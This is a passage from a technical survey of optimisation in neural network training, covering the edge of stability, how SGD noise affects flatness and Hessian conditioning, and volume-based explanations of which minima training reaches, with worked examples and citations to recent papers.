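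The network's normalisation layers may contribute to this result. Multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by 25 leaves its output unchanged but makes the gradient 25 times smaller, so a step changes the direction of the weights 625 times less. Large starting weights may therefore keep the network near its starting point partly because each step changes their direction so little.

The starting point mattered much less with other training methods. With the same initial step size and batches of 128, Adam reduced the spread to 4.3 points. Raising SGD's initial step size to 0.1 reduced it to 8.1 points, and using an initial step size of 0.01 with a strong weight penalty reduced it to 0.3. A standard recipe with a large step size, momentum, augmentation and a weight penalty left no measurable spread and reached 94.2%.

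Das and colleagues explain these differences by adding up the forgetting effect of each step. For batch size b and penalty strength λ, their two measures for SGD are

(1/b) Σ η² for the effect of finite, noisy steps

λ Σ η for the weight penalty

Because the first measure depends on η², training with small steps causes very little forgetting. At a step size of 0.001, the measure reaches only about 0.012 after 5,000 epochs. At a step size of 0.01, the spread was 17.4 points when the penalty measure was 0.94 and less than one point when it was 4.7. Liu and colleagues' schedule gives a penalty measure of about 3.1, and their weight penalty alone recovered most but not all of the lost accuracy. The measures match these results only roughly, because the experiments varied the starting point in different ways and the formulas come from simplified linear models.

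Breaking the conservation law that links the minimum to the starting point does not by itself lead to a flatter minimum. Adam does not conserve a² − w² because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. In an idealised version with tiny steps, both weights move at the same speed regardless of gradient size. From (3, 0.1), they end near (3.21, 0.31), where the sharpness is about 10.4, compared with 9.2 under gradient flow.

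## Does gradient descent avoid sharp or badly conditioned minima?

Gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot normally settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the step size. This limit does not rule out badly conditioned minima. In most networks, training moves towards sharper regions until the sharpness reaches this limit.

### The stability limit

Close to a minimum the loss is nearly quadratic, so the earlier error factor 1 − ηλ applies along each Hessian eigenvector. If the curvature λ exceeds 2/η, the factor is below −1, and the error changes sign and grows at every step. A minimum is linearly stable, meaning that small errors do not grow in this quadratic approximation, if

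sharpness ≤ 2/η

A minimum is unstable for gradient descent if its sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, exceeds 2 divided by the step size. This limit is 200 for a step size of 0.01 and 20 for a step size of 0.1. Gradient descent can still end at an unstable minimum if it has no displacement from the minimum along the unstable direction, but the chance of this from a random start is generally zero. Gradient flow has no such limit because its steps are infinitely small. The step size can therefore change which minimum training reaches from the same starting point.

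### Large steps in the two-weight network

On the loss ½(aw − 1)², gradient flow from (3, 0.1) ends near (3.02, 0.33), where the sharpness is 9.2. This minimum is unstable for gradient descent with a step size of 0.3, because the sharpness exceeds the stability limit of about 6.67. When gradient descent starts from the same point, the product aw, which equals 1 at every minimum, goes from 0.30 to 2.21, −1.00, 3.28, −0.74, 0.60, 0.87 and 0.97. The loss rises from 0.245 to about 2.6 before it falls. The weights settle near (1.51, 0.66), where the sharpness is about 2.7.

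The oscillations lead to a flatter minimum because they shrink a² − w², which gradient flow conserves. Each step multiplies a² − w² by 1 − η²(aw − 1)². In this run, that factor drops as low as 0.53, and a² − w² falls from 8.99 to 1.83.

Other step sizes from the same start give different results:

| Step size | Stability limit | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 8.7 |
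| 0.3 | 6.67 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | none, the weights diverge |

The limit rules out some minima but does not determine which of the others training reaches, or whether it reaches any. At a step size of 0.5, every minimum with sharpness between 2 and 4 is stable, yet the weights grow without bound. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that training on simple problems such as matrix factorization often ends at a sharpness well below the limit, as it does in this problem at a step size of 0.3. Deep networks usually end just below the limit.

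### Sharpness rises to the limit in real networks

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With squared error and a step size of 2/600, the sharpness stayed below the limit. Apart from a brief dip at the beginning, it rose until the network classified 99% of the images correctly. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

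With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 and the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector. The oscillations grew for about 215 steps, until the loss spiked. Training did not diverge but entered a phase called the edge of stability, in which the loss kept falling in the long run, with frequent short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

The two-weight run behaves differently because its sharpness starts above the limit, so it needs only one burst of oscillation, called a catapult, to reach a flatter region. At the edge of stability, progressive sharpening keeps raising the network's sharpness back to the limit, so similar bursts recur.

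When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, a deep image classifier, with gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009 to keep sharpness below the stability limit (2 divided by the step size) throughout training. Such small steps slow training. In a smaller network with cross-entropy loss, training took 3,700 steps when the step size was small enough that sharpness never reached the limit, and 1,000 steps with a larger step size.

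Sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, sharpness usually fell again late in training, because this loss becomes less curved as predictions become more confident. The step size therefore does not always explain low sharpness at the end of such a run.

Language models also train near the limit. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, trained a 150-million-parameter transformer with Adam on 3 billion tokens of text. At several checkpoints they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, froze Adam's scaling of the parameters, and continued training with step sizes from a quarter to four times the original. Some runs diverged at the original step size, but none did at half that size, so the model was at most a factor of two beyond the limit. This result excludes the 1% of sequences with the most extreme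 curvature. When those were included, nearly all the runs diverged. The limit followed the full-batch theory for large batches, but also depended on gradient noise for small ones.

### How oscillation lowers sharpness

On a quadratic loss, oscillations above the limit would grow forever. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the third-order term of the loss stops them. Let u be the top eigenvector, S the sharpness, and x the current displacement along u from a reference point. The gradient is then approximately

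∇L + S·x·u + ½x²∇S

with ∇L and ∇S taken at the reference point. The middle term changes sign whenever x does, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The last term does not cancel, because x² is positive on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term pushes the weights in the direction −∇S, in which the sharpness falls fastest.

Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Damian and colleagues reduce the dynamics to two equations:

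x → −(1 + ηy)·x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α = −∇L·∇S is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖². The equations produce a cycle:

1. While x is small, the sharpness rises by about ηα per step.
2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, x grows exponentially and changes sign at every step.
3. When |x| exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness starts to fall.
4. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the oscillations shrink and the cycle starts again.

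Averaged over these cycles, gradient descent approximately minimises the loss under the constraint that the sharpness is at most 2/η. Consistent with this, Cohen and colleagues trained with a step size of η = 2/200 for 6,000 steps and then cut it to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

The analysis assumes that α is positive, so it assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it. It also assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the limit, but real networks can have several.

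Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, simplified the description by averaging out the oscillations. The averaged path follows a differential equation that they call a central flow. With one direction at the limit, and with time measured so that gradient flow is dθ/dt = −∇L, it takes the form

dθ/dt = −∇L − (α/β)∇S

The second term exactly cancels the rise in sharpness, so S stays at 2/η. The loss along this path never rises, because α² is at most β‖∇L‖². The loss measured in training is higher and uneven because the oscillations add to it. The derivation is informal, but the resulting flows accurately predicted the long-run paths of several kinds of network.

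A central flow departs from gradient flow once the sharpness reaches the limit, and this can affect what the network learns as well as how sharp its minimum is. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a network to tell cars from trucks. When its sharpness reached the limit, they continued training one copy with the same step size and another with half of it. The copy that stayed at the limit learned mislabelled images and artificially distorted ones faster, but typical and ambiguous images more slowly. This difference appeared while the second copy was still below its new limit, and it was smaller in tasks with more classes.

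### Why sharpness rises in the first place

Progressive sharpening still has no general explanation, but the two-weight network gives a simple example. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), gradient descent increases both weights to fit the training example, and larger weights make the output more sensitive to changes in either one. The sharpness is 0.75 at the start and 2 at the minimum, (1, 1).

Researchers have proved that sharpening occurs in a few other simple models. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists proofs for two-layer linear networks and for models that are quadratic in their parameters. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) gives a proof for a small ReLU classifier with logistic loss. From suitable starting weights, some examples move closer to the boundary between the classes, where this loss is most curved, and this raises the sharpness above 2/η. In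 experiments with larger networks, *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that sharpening increases with data set size and depth.

Sharpening before the limit seems to depend on the network and the data, and hardly at all on the optimizer's memory of past gradients. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three kinds of image classifier with ten optimizers, including several forms of momentum, and a wide range of step sizes. They calculated an effective step size for each optimizer by multiplying the step size by the optimizer's total long-run response to a single gradient. The curves of sharpness and loss against effective step size almost coincided until each optimizer reached its own limit.

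Sharpness did not always rise in these experiments. It fell at first in the typical run, and it ended below its starting value when the limit was lower than that value. It also ended low at the smallest step sizes, which Lee and Lee treat as a separate regime. But every run had 200,000 steps, so the runs with the smallest steps may have covered only the early part of the same path.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers a reason why the curvature approaches 2/η from any starting point. Litman measures the curvature along each step and averages it over the run, weighting each step by its squared length. Let E be the sum of these squared lengths. Then

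average curvature = 2/η − 2(starting loss − current loss)/E

The loss can fall only by a limited amount, so if E keeps growing, the average must approach 2/η. But E may stop growing, because the steps shrink quickly when gradient descent converges below 2/η. In the two-weight run with a step size of 0.01, the average stays near 9, although 2/η is 200.

The average curvature also does not determine the final sharpness. With a step size of 0.3, E is about 9.07 and the average curvature is 6.61, close to the limit of 6.67, but the run ends at a sharpness of 2.7. The average depends mostly on the long early steps and very little on the final approach.

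### Convergence proofs at the edge

Standard convergence proofs require the sharpness to stay below 2/η. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, removed this requirement for two-weight losses of the form l(aw), where l has a minimum at which

p = 3(l‴)² − l″·l⁗ > 0

If gradient descent starts near such a minimum with a sharpness slightly above the limit, and the step size is small enough, it converges. With a small gap between the starting sharpness and the limit, the final sharpness is

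2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/p

plus smaller corrections. For the loss ½(a²w² − 1)², which Zhu and colleagues had studied up to a constant factor, this gives 2/η − 2η. With a step size of 0.1 the final sharpness is about 19.8, just below the limit of 20. For the plain squared loss ½(aw − 1)², the third and fourth derivatives of l are zero, so p = 0 and the theorem does not apply. This is consistent with the large gap between 2.7 and 6.67 in the earlier example.

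*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) extends the argument to surfaces of minima in larger networks. The weights oscillate across the surface between two points while drifting along it towards lower sharpness. Once the sharpness falls below the limit, the oscillations die out and the weights converge.

The theorem covers a step size exactly equal to 2 divided by the sharpness of a nearby minimum. It requires a single largest eigenvalue, positive curvature in every direction off the surface, and a sharpness that changes along the surface. It also requires a condition on the third and fourth derivatives that keeps the oscillations from growing without limit. Experiments suggest that practical networks meet this condition, but Gan notes that no theory explains why. Like the theorem for two weights, this one assumes that training starts near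 a minimum, so it does not show that training gets there from an ordinary starting point.

### Limits for momentum and Adam

Momentum changes the limit. In Polyak's version, the error along an eigenvector with curvature λ follows

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηλx_t + β(x_t − x_{t−1})

where β is the fraction of the previous move that the optimizer adds to the new one. At the boundary of stability the error changes sign at every step but keeps its size. Setting x_{t+1} and x_{t−1} equal to −x_t gives ηλ = 2 + 2β. Cohen and colleagues derived this limit and the one for Nesterov's version, which computes the gradient after adding the previous move:

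- Polyak momentum: (2 + 2β)/η
- Nesterov momentum: (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η)

With step size η = 0.01 and momentum β = 0.9, the stability limit on sharpness is 380 for Polyak momentum and about 136 for Nesterov momentum, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. In experiments, the sharpness rose to each method's limit and then levelled off.

Adam also divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its gradients. Its limit therefore applies to the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the same rescaling. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that this quantity levelled off at 38/η in full-batch training. The number comes from

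(2/η)·(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

with Adam's usual momentum setting of β₁ = 0.9.

Adam's stability limit applies to the preconditioned sharpness, which is measured after Adam's rescaling of each weight's step, and does not bound the ordinary sharpness. For example, if two weights have curvatures of 1,000 and 1, and Adam divides their steps by those same numbers, both preconditioned curvatures are 1. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that the ordinary sharpness can keep rising while the preconditioned sharpness stays at its limit. Training with Adam at the edge of stability is therefore not evidence of a flat minimum in the usual sense.

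### The limit does not control conditioning

The stability limit applies only to the largest eigenvalue, so a badly conditioned minimum can be stable. With a step size of 0.3, a minimum with curvatures 7 and 7 is unstable even though its condition number k is 1, while a minimum with curvatures 6 and 0.001 is stable even though k is 6,000.

Limiting the sharpness improves conditioning only if the smallest nonzero eigenvalue stays above some positive bound. The two-pair network has such a bound. If its loss is the sum of the two pairs' losses, each pair contributes one nonzero eigenvalue, a² + w², which is at least 2 at any minimum. A stable minimum therefore has k of at most 1/η, or about 3.3 with a step size of 0.3. The minimum with k of about 50 is stable only for step sizes below 0.02. Larger networks may have no useful lower bound. For example, two nearly identical training inputs can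 make one of the nonzero eigenvalues very small.

Sareen and colleagues suggest that optimizers bypass badly conditioned minima. Stability supports this only when the bad conditioning comes from a large top eigenvalue. For example, splitting a neuron with shares of 11 and −10 gave curvatures of 2 and 3,536, so gradient descent is unstable at that minimum for any step size above 0.0006. If a minimum is badly conditioned because its smallest nonzero eigenvalue is tiny, stability gives no reason to expect optimizers to avoid it.

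A network can train near the stability limit and still have extremely uneven curvature. In the language model that Meterez and colleagues studied, the Hessian's estimated positive eigenvalues ranged down to about a millionth of the largest one. Much of this range followed a power law, and the shape of its tail was nearly the same with and without Adam's rescaling. The model had not reached a minimum, since its loss was still well above zero and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues.

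The limit on sharpness also depends on the step size, which practitioners usually change during training. Meterez and colleagues found that as the step size decayed towards the end of a run, the model left the edge of stability and its curvature began to grow again. A large step size early in training therefore does not keep sharpness low once the step size shrinks.

### When the flatter solution is worse

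Avoiding sharp regions is not always useful, even for reducing the training loss. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with the largest step sizes that still allowed gradient descent to converge. They doubled or halved each step size until the loss only just met a loose requirement that allowed it to rise temporarily. With these step sizes, training ran at the edge of stability from the start.

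With squared error and K classes, the sharpness in some runs fell to 2/K, its lowest possible value. It cannot go lower because the output layer's biases give a diagonal block of the Hessian with K eigenvalues of 2/K, and the largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix is at least as large as that of any such block. Galli and colleagues found that these flattest points were saddle points, where the gradient nearly vanished and training stalled at a high loss. Keeping the step size below K, so that the stability limit stayed above 2/K, made these runs succeed. Runs that passed through slightly sharper regions often reached a very low training loss and high test accuracy.

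Large steps can also lead to a global minimum that performs worse on new data. In *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) studied linear recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a summary of it in a hidden state. They trained the networks to predict the next item in short sequences, then tested them on much longer ones.

Training data can leave undetermined how a recurrent network behaves on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Consider a network with one hidden unit. At each step it multiplies its hidden state by w₁ and adds w₂ times the new input, and its prediction is w₃ times the state. If each training sequence has only one input, the loss depends on the product w₂w₃ but not on w₁. The training loss is therefore the same for w₁ = 0.5 and w₁ = 1.5, but the effect of an input fades over time with the first value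 and grows more than 3,000-fold over 20 further steps with the second.

Kamber and Parhi trained networks with 128 hidden units on sequences of up to 16 inputs. The networks were large enough that all global minima gave identical predictions on sequences up to that length. They trained each network to within numerical precision of the lowest possible loss and tested it on sequences of 10,000 items. Step sizes of 0.016 and 0.017 kept training below the edge of stability, and these networks predicted almost as well as the best possible predictor. Every network that reached the edge of stability ended at a flatter minimum but failed on sequences longer than those used in training, and larger steps made the failure worse.

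The larger steps favoured recurrent weights that amplified the hidden state more, like w₁ = 1.5 in the small example. Kamber and Parhi suggest that minima with less amplification cannot be as flat, so a large step size makes all of them unstable. If so, the stability limit rules out the solutions that work on long sequences. They have not proved this, and some minima with low amplification might be flat enough to remain stable. They also cite earlier experiments in which large step sizes helped transformers with longer sequences, so the effect may not extend beyond recurrent networks.

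## What does the noise in stochastic gradient descent add?

Each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is noisy because it uses a random minibatch of examples. This noise lowers the maximum curvature at which training remains stable and can move the parameters from one valley of the loss to another. Both effects usually favour flatter minima, but uneven noise in the training labels can instead lead SGD to a sharper minimum.

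### Stability when examples differ in curvature

At a global minimum with zero loss on every example, every minibatch gradient is zero. Close to it, the noise makes the error shrink or grow by a random factor at each step. Suppose the network has one parameter and the loss on example i is ½aᵢx². A step on that example alone multiplies the error x by 1 − ηaᵢ. Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, describe a minimum by its sharpness a, here the average of the aᵢ, and its non-uniformity s, here their standard deviation. With batches of B independently drawn examples, each step multiplies the expected squared error by

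(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B

This factor can stay at or below 1 only if a ≤ 2/η and s ≤ √B/η. The limit on a is the full-batch stability limit. The limit on s comes from the noise and rules out minima where the curvature varies too much between examples. The step size affects both limits, but the batch size affects only the second.

For example, suppose half the examples have curvature 5 and half have curvature 25, and the step size is 0.1. The average curvature is 15, so full-batch gradient descent halves the error at every step. The expected squared error grows by 25% per step with batches of one, but shrinks by 25% per step with batches of two.

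The expected squared error can be misleading, because a few runs with huge errors can dominate it. With batches of one, each step in this example multiplies the error by 0.5 or −1.5. One step of each kind shrinks the error to three quarters of its size, so almost every run converges even though the expected squared error grows. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* therefore uses the long-run growth rate of the logarithm of the error, which must be negative for runs to converge. The proof requires additional regularity assumptions about the minimum.

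*Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which training switched from gradient descent to SGD shortly before convergence. The parameters left the minimum they had been approaching and settled at another global minimum with slightly lower test error. In a deep classifier trained on images of clothing, the non-uniformity of the SGD solutions stayed just below the predicted limit.

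With many parameters, the noise limits the combined size of the eigenvalues. For squared error, Wu, Wang and Su (2022) proved that the square root of the sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues is at most of order √B/η at a linearly stable minimum. In *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Wu and Su (2023) derived an upper limit of 2/η on the trace, regardless of the number of parameters or examples.

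Batches of one show why the trace matters. Suppose 100 examples have perpendicular output gradients, each with squared length 50. At zero loss, the full Hessian has 100 nonzero eigenvalues of 0.5, far below the full-batch limit of 20 for a step size of 0.1. But the trace is 50, which exceeds 20, and a step on one example multiplies the error along that example's gradient by 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4. The noise therefore makes SGD unstable at this minimum, even though the minimum is flat and its condition number k is 1.

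### The edge of stochastic stability

During SGD, the full-batch sharpness usually levels off below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that batch sharpness levels off at 2/η. Batch sharpness is the curvature of a minibatch's loss along that minibatch's gradient, averaged over minibatches. In the example with 100 perpendicular gradients, batch sharpness is 50 and full-batch sharpness is 0.5. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), an oscillating loss does not prove that SGD has reached its stability limit, because the loss can oscillate for other reasons.

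*SGD at the Edge of Stability* explains the lower full-batch sharpness by adding noise to the self-stabilization equations described earlier. The displacement x along the top eigenvector now follows

x → −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

where y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, and ζ is random noise with variance σ². On average, the sharpness stays constant only if the mean of x² is 2α/β, where α is the rate of progressive sharpening and β the strength of the force that opposes it. The noise adds η²σ² to the mean of x² at every step. To cancel this growth, the factor 1 + ηy must be below 1 on average, which makes y negative. Solving for y gives

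average sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

Smaller batches have noisier gradients, so they produce a larger gap. In a tanh network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 200, the sharpness levelled off at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, the sharpness fell from about 202 with the full batch to 131 with batches of 50. The formula predicts a gap proportional to 1/B, but in the tanh network the gap shrank slightly faster as the batch size B grew, as B to the power −1.27.

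The derivation assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the limit, that α and β stay constant, and that x and y are nearly uncorrelated. The experiments mainly test how the gap changes with batch size, because its predicted size is sensitive to how one measures α. The formula applies only before training reaches a global minimum, because α and σ² both vanish at zero loss.

### Switching off the noise to identify the valley

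Stability limits exclude some minima but do not determine which of the others SGD reaches. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* by training a small network on handwritten digits with a batch size of 50 and a step size of 0.05. At chosen times, they copied the network and continued training the copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without noise, the copy descends into the valley it is already in, so its endpoint identifies the valley the SGD run occupied at that time.

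Yang and colleagues defined flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues, so if all ten equal 20, the flatness is 0.05. On average over 20 repeats, copies that branched off later ended at flatter points with lower test loss. The trend weakened after the freezing time, their term for when SGD stops moving between valleys.

They found the freezing time by comparing the test images that different endpoints misclassified. Their similarity score divides the number of images that both endpoints get wrong by the number that at least one gets wrong. If two endpoints make 200 errors each and share 150, the score is 150/250, or 0.6. The freezing time is the earliest branching time after which all endpoints are highly similar. In most settings, it came no later than when training accuracy reached 100%.

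Yang and colleagues then varied the step size from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting from the same starting point. A larger ratio of step size to batch size made freezing happen later, with time measured as the number of steps times the step size. The endpoints were also more widely spread and flatter on average, but test accuracy changed little.

Their explanation is that SGD noise is stronger in directions of high curvature, so it shakes the parameters out of sharp valleys more easily. In a simplified model with two equally deep valleys, the escape rate depends mainly on

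exp(−barrier height / (noise level × curvature))

With a barrier height of 1, a noise level of 0.1 and curvatures of 1 and 2, this factor is about 150 times larger for the sharper valley. Doubling the noise level reduces the ratio to about 12, so stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley in a fixed landscape. But in the model, barriers rise and valleys flatten as training proceeds. Stronger noise keeps the parameters moving for longer, which more than offsets the weaker preference.

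In the model, noise can favour flat valleys even when all of them are stable, but this result depends on assumed changes in the landscape. The flatness measurements are also hard to interpret. Flatness kept rising during full-batch training, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. With cross-entropy, curvature also falls as predictions become more confident, so greater flatness need not mean that training has reached a different valley.

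### How noise can lead to sharper minima

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, reached a different conclusion with a model they could solve exactly. They start from an established approximation, in which SGD with small steps minimises

L(θ) + (η/4) × (average squared length of the minibatch gradient)

SGD is then biased toward the global minimum of L where the minibatch gradients fluctuate least. Full-batch gradient descent lacks this bias because its gradient is zero at every global minimum.

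The model is a linear network whose training answers contain noise that it cannot fit, so minibatch gradients keep fluctuating even at a global minimum. Xu and colleagues measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. Consider two layers of weights, two uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, and two outputs that should each copy one input. The noise has variance 1 in the first output and 100 in the second. Let one hidden neuron carry each signal, with outgoing weights p and q and incoming weights 1/p and 1/q. Then

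trace = 2(p² + q²) + 2(1/p² + 1/q²)

fluctuation = 2(p² + 100q²) + 101(1/p² + 1/q²)

The trace is lowest at p = q = 1, where it equals 8. The fluctuation is lowest at p² ≈ 7.1 and q² ≈ 0.71, where the trace is 18.7.

The two minima differ because every hidden neuron has trainable connections to both outputs, even if some of these weights are zero. Either neuron's activity therefore multiplies the noise from both outputs, which has a total variance of 101. The outgoing weight p multiplies only the noise from the first output, which has variance 1. SGD can reduce the total fluctuation by making the first neuron less active and its outgoing weight larger, even though this raises the trace.

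Xu and colleagues proved that all minimizers of the modified loss have the same Hessian eigenvalues, so in this theory the starting point does not affect the final sharpness. SGD selects the flattest minimum if and only if the noise is uncorrelated between outputs and equally strong in each. Otherwise, the selected minimum can be arbitrarily sharp. For a three-layer version of the example with noise standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, their formula gives a trace of about 258, while the lowest possible value is 12.

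In their experiments with such a network, the trace rose during SGD training and stopped rising when they switched to full-batch gradient descent, so the effect is distinct from ordinary progressive sharpening, which also occurs without noise. Small ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers also ended at sharper points when the label noise was more uneven.

The result is compatible with Damian, Ma and Lee's earlier proof that label noise favours flat minima, because that proof covers networks with one output, where the noise cannot differ between outputs. The new theory covers only small steps, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that large steps might suppress the sharpening.

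### Fisher-based sharpness

Ordinary sharpness changes when a ReLU neuron's weights are rescaled, even though the network's function does not. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, propose a measure intended to avoid this problem, Tr(G⁻¹H). Here H is the Hessian and G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's predicted probabilities are to its parameters. They argue that SGD favours minima where this measure is low, under four assumptions:

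- G has no zero eigenvalues near any minimum, and its condition number is bounded there.
- Every local minimum has zero loss.
- The covariance of the minibatch noise is proportional to G.
- Loss barriers separate the minima.

Their measurements on two image data sets support the third assumption for the diagonal entries of the matrices, where the average cosine similarity was above 0.99. But ReLU networks violate the first assumption, because their rescaling symmetry gives G a zero eigenvalue.

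The derivation also does not establish the preference. Ahmed and colleagues' proposed probability distribution solves their equation in general only if G is twice the identity matrix. They acknowledge that the resulting probability of ending near a minimum depends only on the determinant of H, and that G enters through an algebraic identity. The derivation is therefore at most an argument about the volume around a minimum.

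### Effective width collapse

Noise can also affect how many different neurons a network uses. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, studied infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with a penalty on large weights and added Gaussian noise. They proved that as this noise tends to zero, the neurons' incoming weights and biases line up along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two groups, including the division that leaves one group empty. For ten points in general position in a plane, P is 46, so there are at most 91 directions. Neurons that share a direction can be merged into one without changing the function, so the network's effective width is finite.

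The theorem assumes that the distribution of trained weights approaches a limit as the noise vanishes. It also requires the weight penalty, so it does not isolate the effect of noise. The aligned neurons resemble the split copies in Sareen and colleagues' construction, but the theorem does not determine how the aligned neurons divide the output, and therefore does not determine sharpness or conditioning.

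### When noise favours flat minima, and what it does to conditioning

The opposing results apply under different conditions. If a network fits every example exactly, the gradient does not fluctuate at any global minimum, so Xu and colleagues' mechanism cannot favour one over another. Stability limits and movement between valleys can still lead SGD to flatter minima. If the answers contain noise that the network cannot fit, SGD keeps drifting among the global minima, and whether it moves towards flatter or sharper ones depends on how evenly the noise is spread across the outputs.

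With small steps and no label noise, SGD's randomness may have almost no effect on which minimum it reaches. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studied student networks with quadratic activations, trained on each example only once. At small step sizes, SGD followed gradient flow on the expected loss, and a conserved quantity made it converge to the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point.

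None of these studies measures the condition number of the Hessian. Xu and colleagues plot the condition numbers of the weight matrices instead. The stability results, like the full-batch limit, do not control k. Yang and colleagues' flatness measure doesn't either. It is the same for ten eigenvalues of 10 as for five of 100 and five of 1, although the ratio of largest to smallest is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

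Their theorem nevertheless determines k, because it fixes all the Hessian's eigenvalues. In the two-output example, the flattest minimum has four nonzero eigenvalues of 2, so k = 1. The minimum that SGD selects has eigenvalues of about 8.5, 7.2, 2.1 and 0.85, so k = 10, the same as the ratio of the two noise standard deviations. If both outputs are equally noisy, SGD selects the minimum with k = 1. This example qualifies Sareen and colleagues' suggestion that gradient noise steers training away from badly conditioned minima, because even in a small linear network, uneven noise can lead SGD to a minimum that is sharper and worse conditioned than the flattest one.

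## Are good minima reached because they fill more of the space?

Good minima often fill more of the parameter space than bad ones, but this only partly explains which minima training reaches. Networks with random weights that happen to fit the training data often predict new data better than chance, even though no optimizer chose the weights. In most direct comparisons, networks trained by gradient descent predict better still, so gradient descent does more than pick a fitting network at random.

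### Three different volumes

In arguments about volume, "volume" can mean the size of the low-loss region around one trained network or the size of a basin of attraction, the two meanings of "basin" distinguished earlier. It can also mean the total for all perfectly fitting networks that generalise, compared with the total for those that do not.

Only the basin of attraction, weighted by the initialization distribution, gives the probability that training ends at a particular minimum. Researchers use the other two as substitutes because they are easier to measure.

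The size of a minimum's low-loss region can be a poor guide to how often gradient descent reaches it. Suppose a loss in one parameter has minima at −1 and 1 and a single peak at 0. Even if the valley at −1 is a hundred times narrower near its bottom, gradient flow from a uniformly random start between −2 and 2 ends there half the time. The sizes of low-loss regions also can't explain why plain SGD ends at a worse minimum when it starts from weights that have memorised random labels, because those sizes are the same for every start.

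Scherlis and Belrose separate the effect of volume from that of the optimizer. For two regions A and B with equally low training loss, the probabilities P of ending in each satisfy

log(P(A)/P(B)) = log(volume of A / volume of B) + log(density in A / density in B)

A region's volume here means the probability that random starting weights fall in it. Its density is the fraction of networks in it divided by its volume, so every region has density 1 before training. If region A has a million times the volume of region B, but training makes B a hundred million times as dense as A, networks end in B a hundred times as often as in A.

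Scherlis and Belrose endorse a version of the volume hypothesis in which the volume term stays larger than the density term until the end of training. They think it is probably false that training samples networks exactly as Bayesian inference would, which is a stronger version of the hypothesis. Even on a quadratic loss, gradient descent shrinks the spread of networks much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, and the resulting distribution does not match the Bayesian one.

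### The chance of starting near a global minimum

Sareen and colleagues calculated how one extra neuron changes the probability that random starting weights already lie near a global minimum. Their network has one input, one output and n hidden neurons, and its weights start uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. They assume that the Hessian has full rank, so the region with loss below ε around each minimum is approximately an ellipsoid. Adding up the n! reorderings of the neurons gives a probability that simplifies to

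Pₙ = (πεn/2)ⁿ / √det H

For n = 10, ε = 10⁻⁸ and a determinant of 1, this is about 10⁻⁶⁸.

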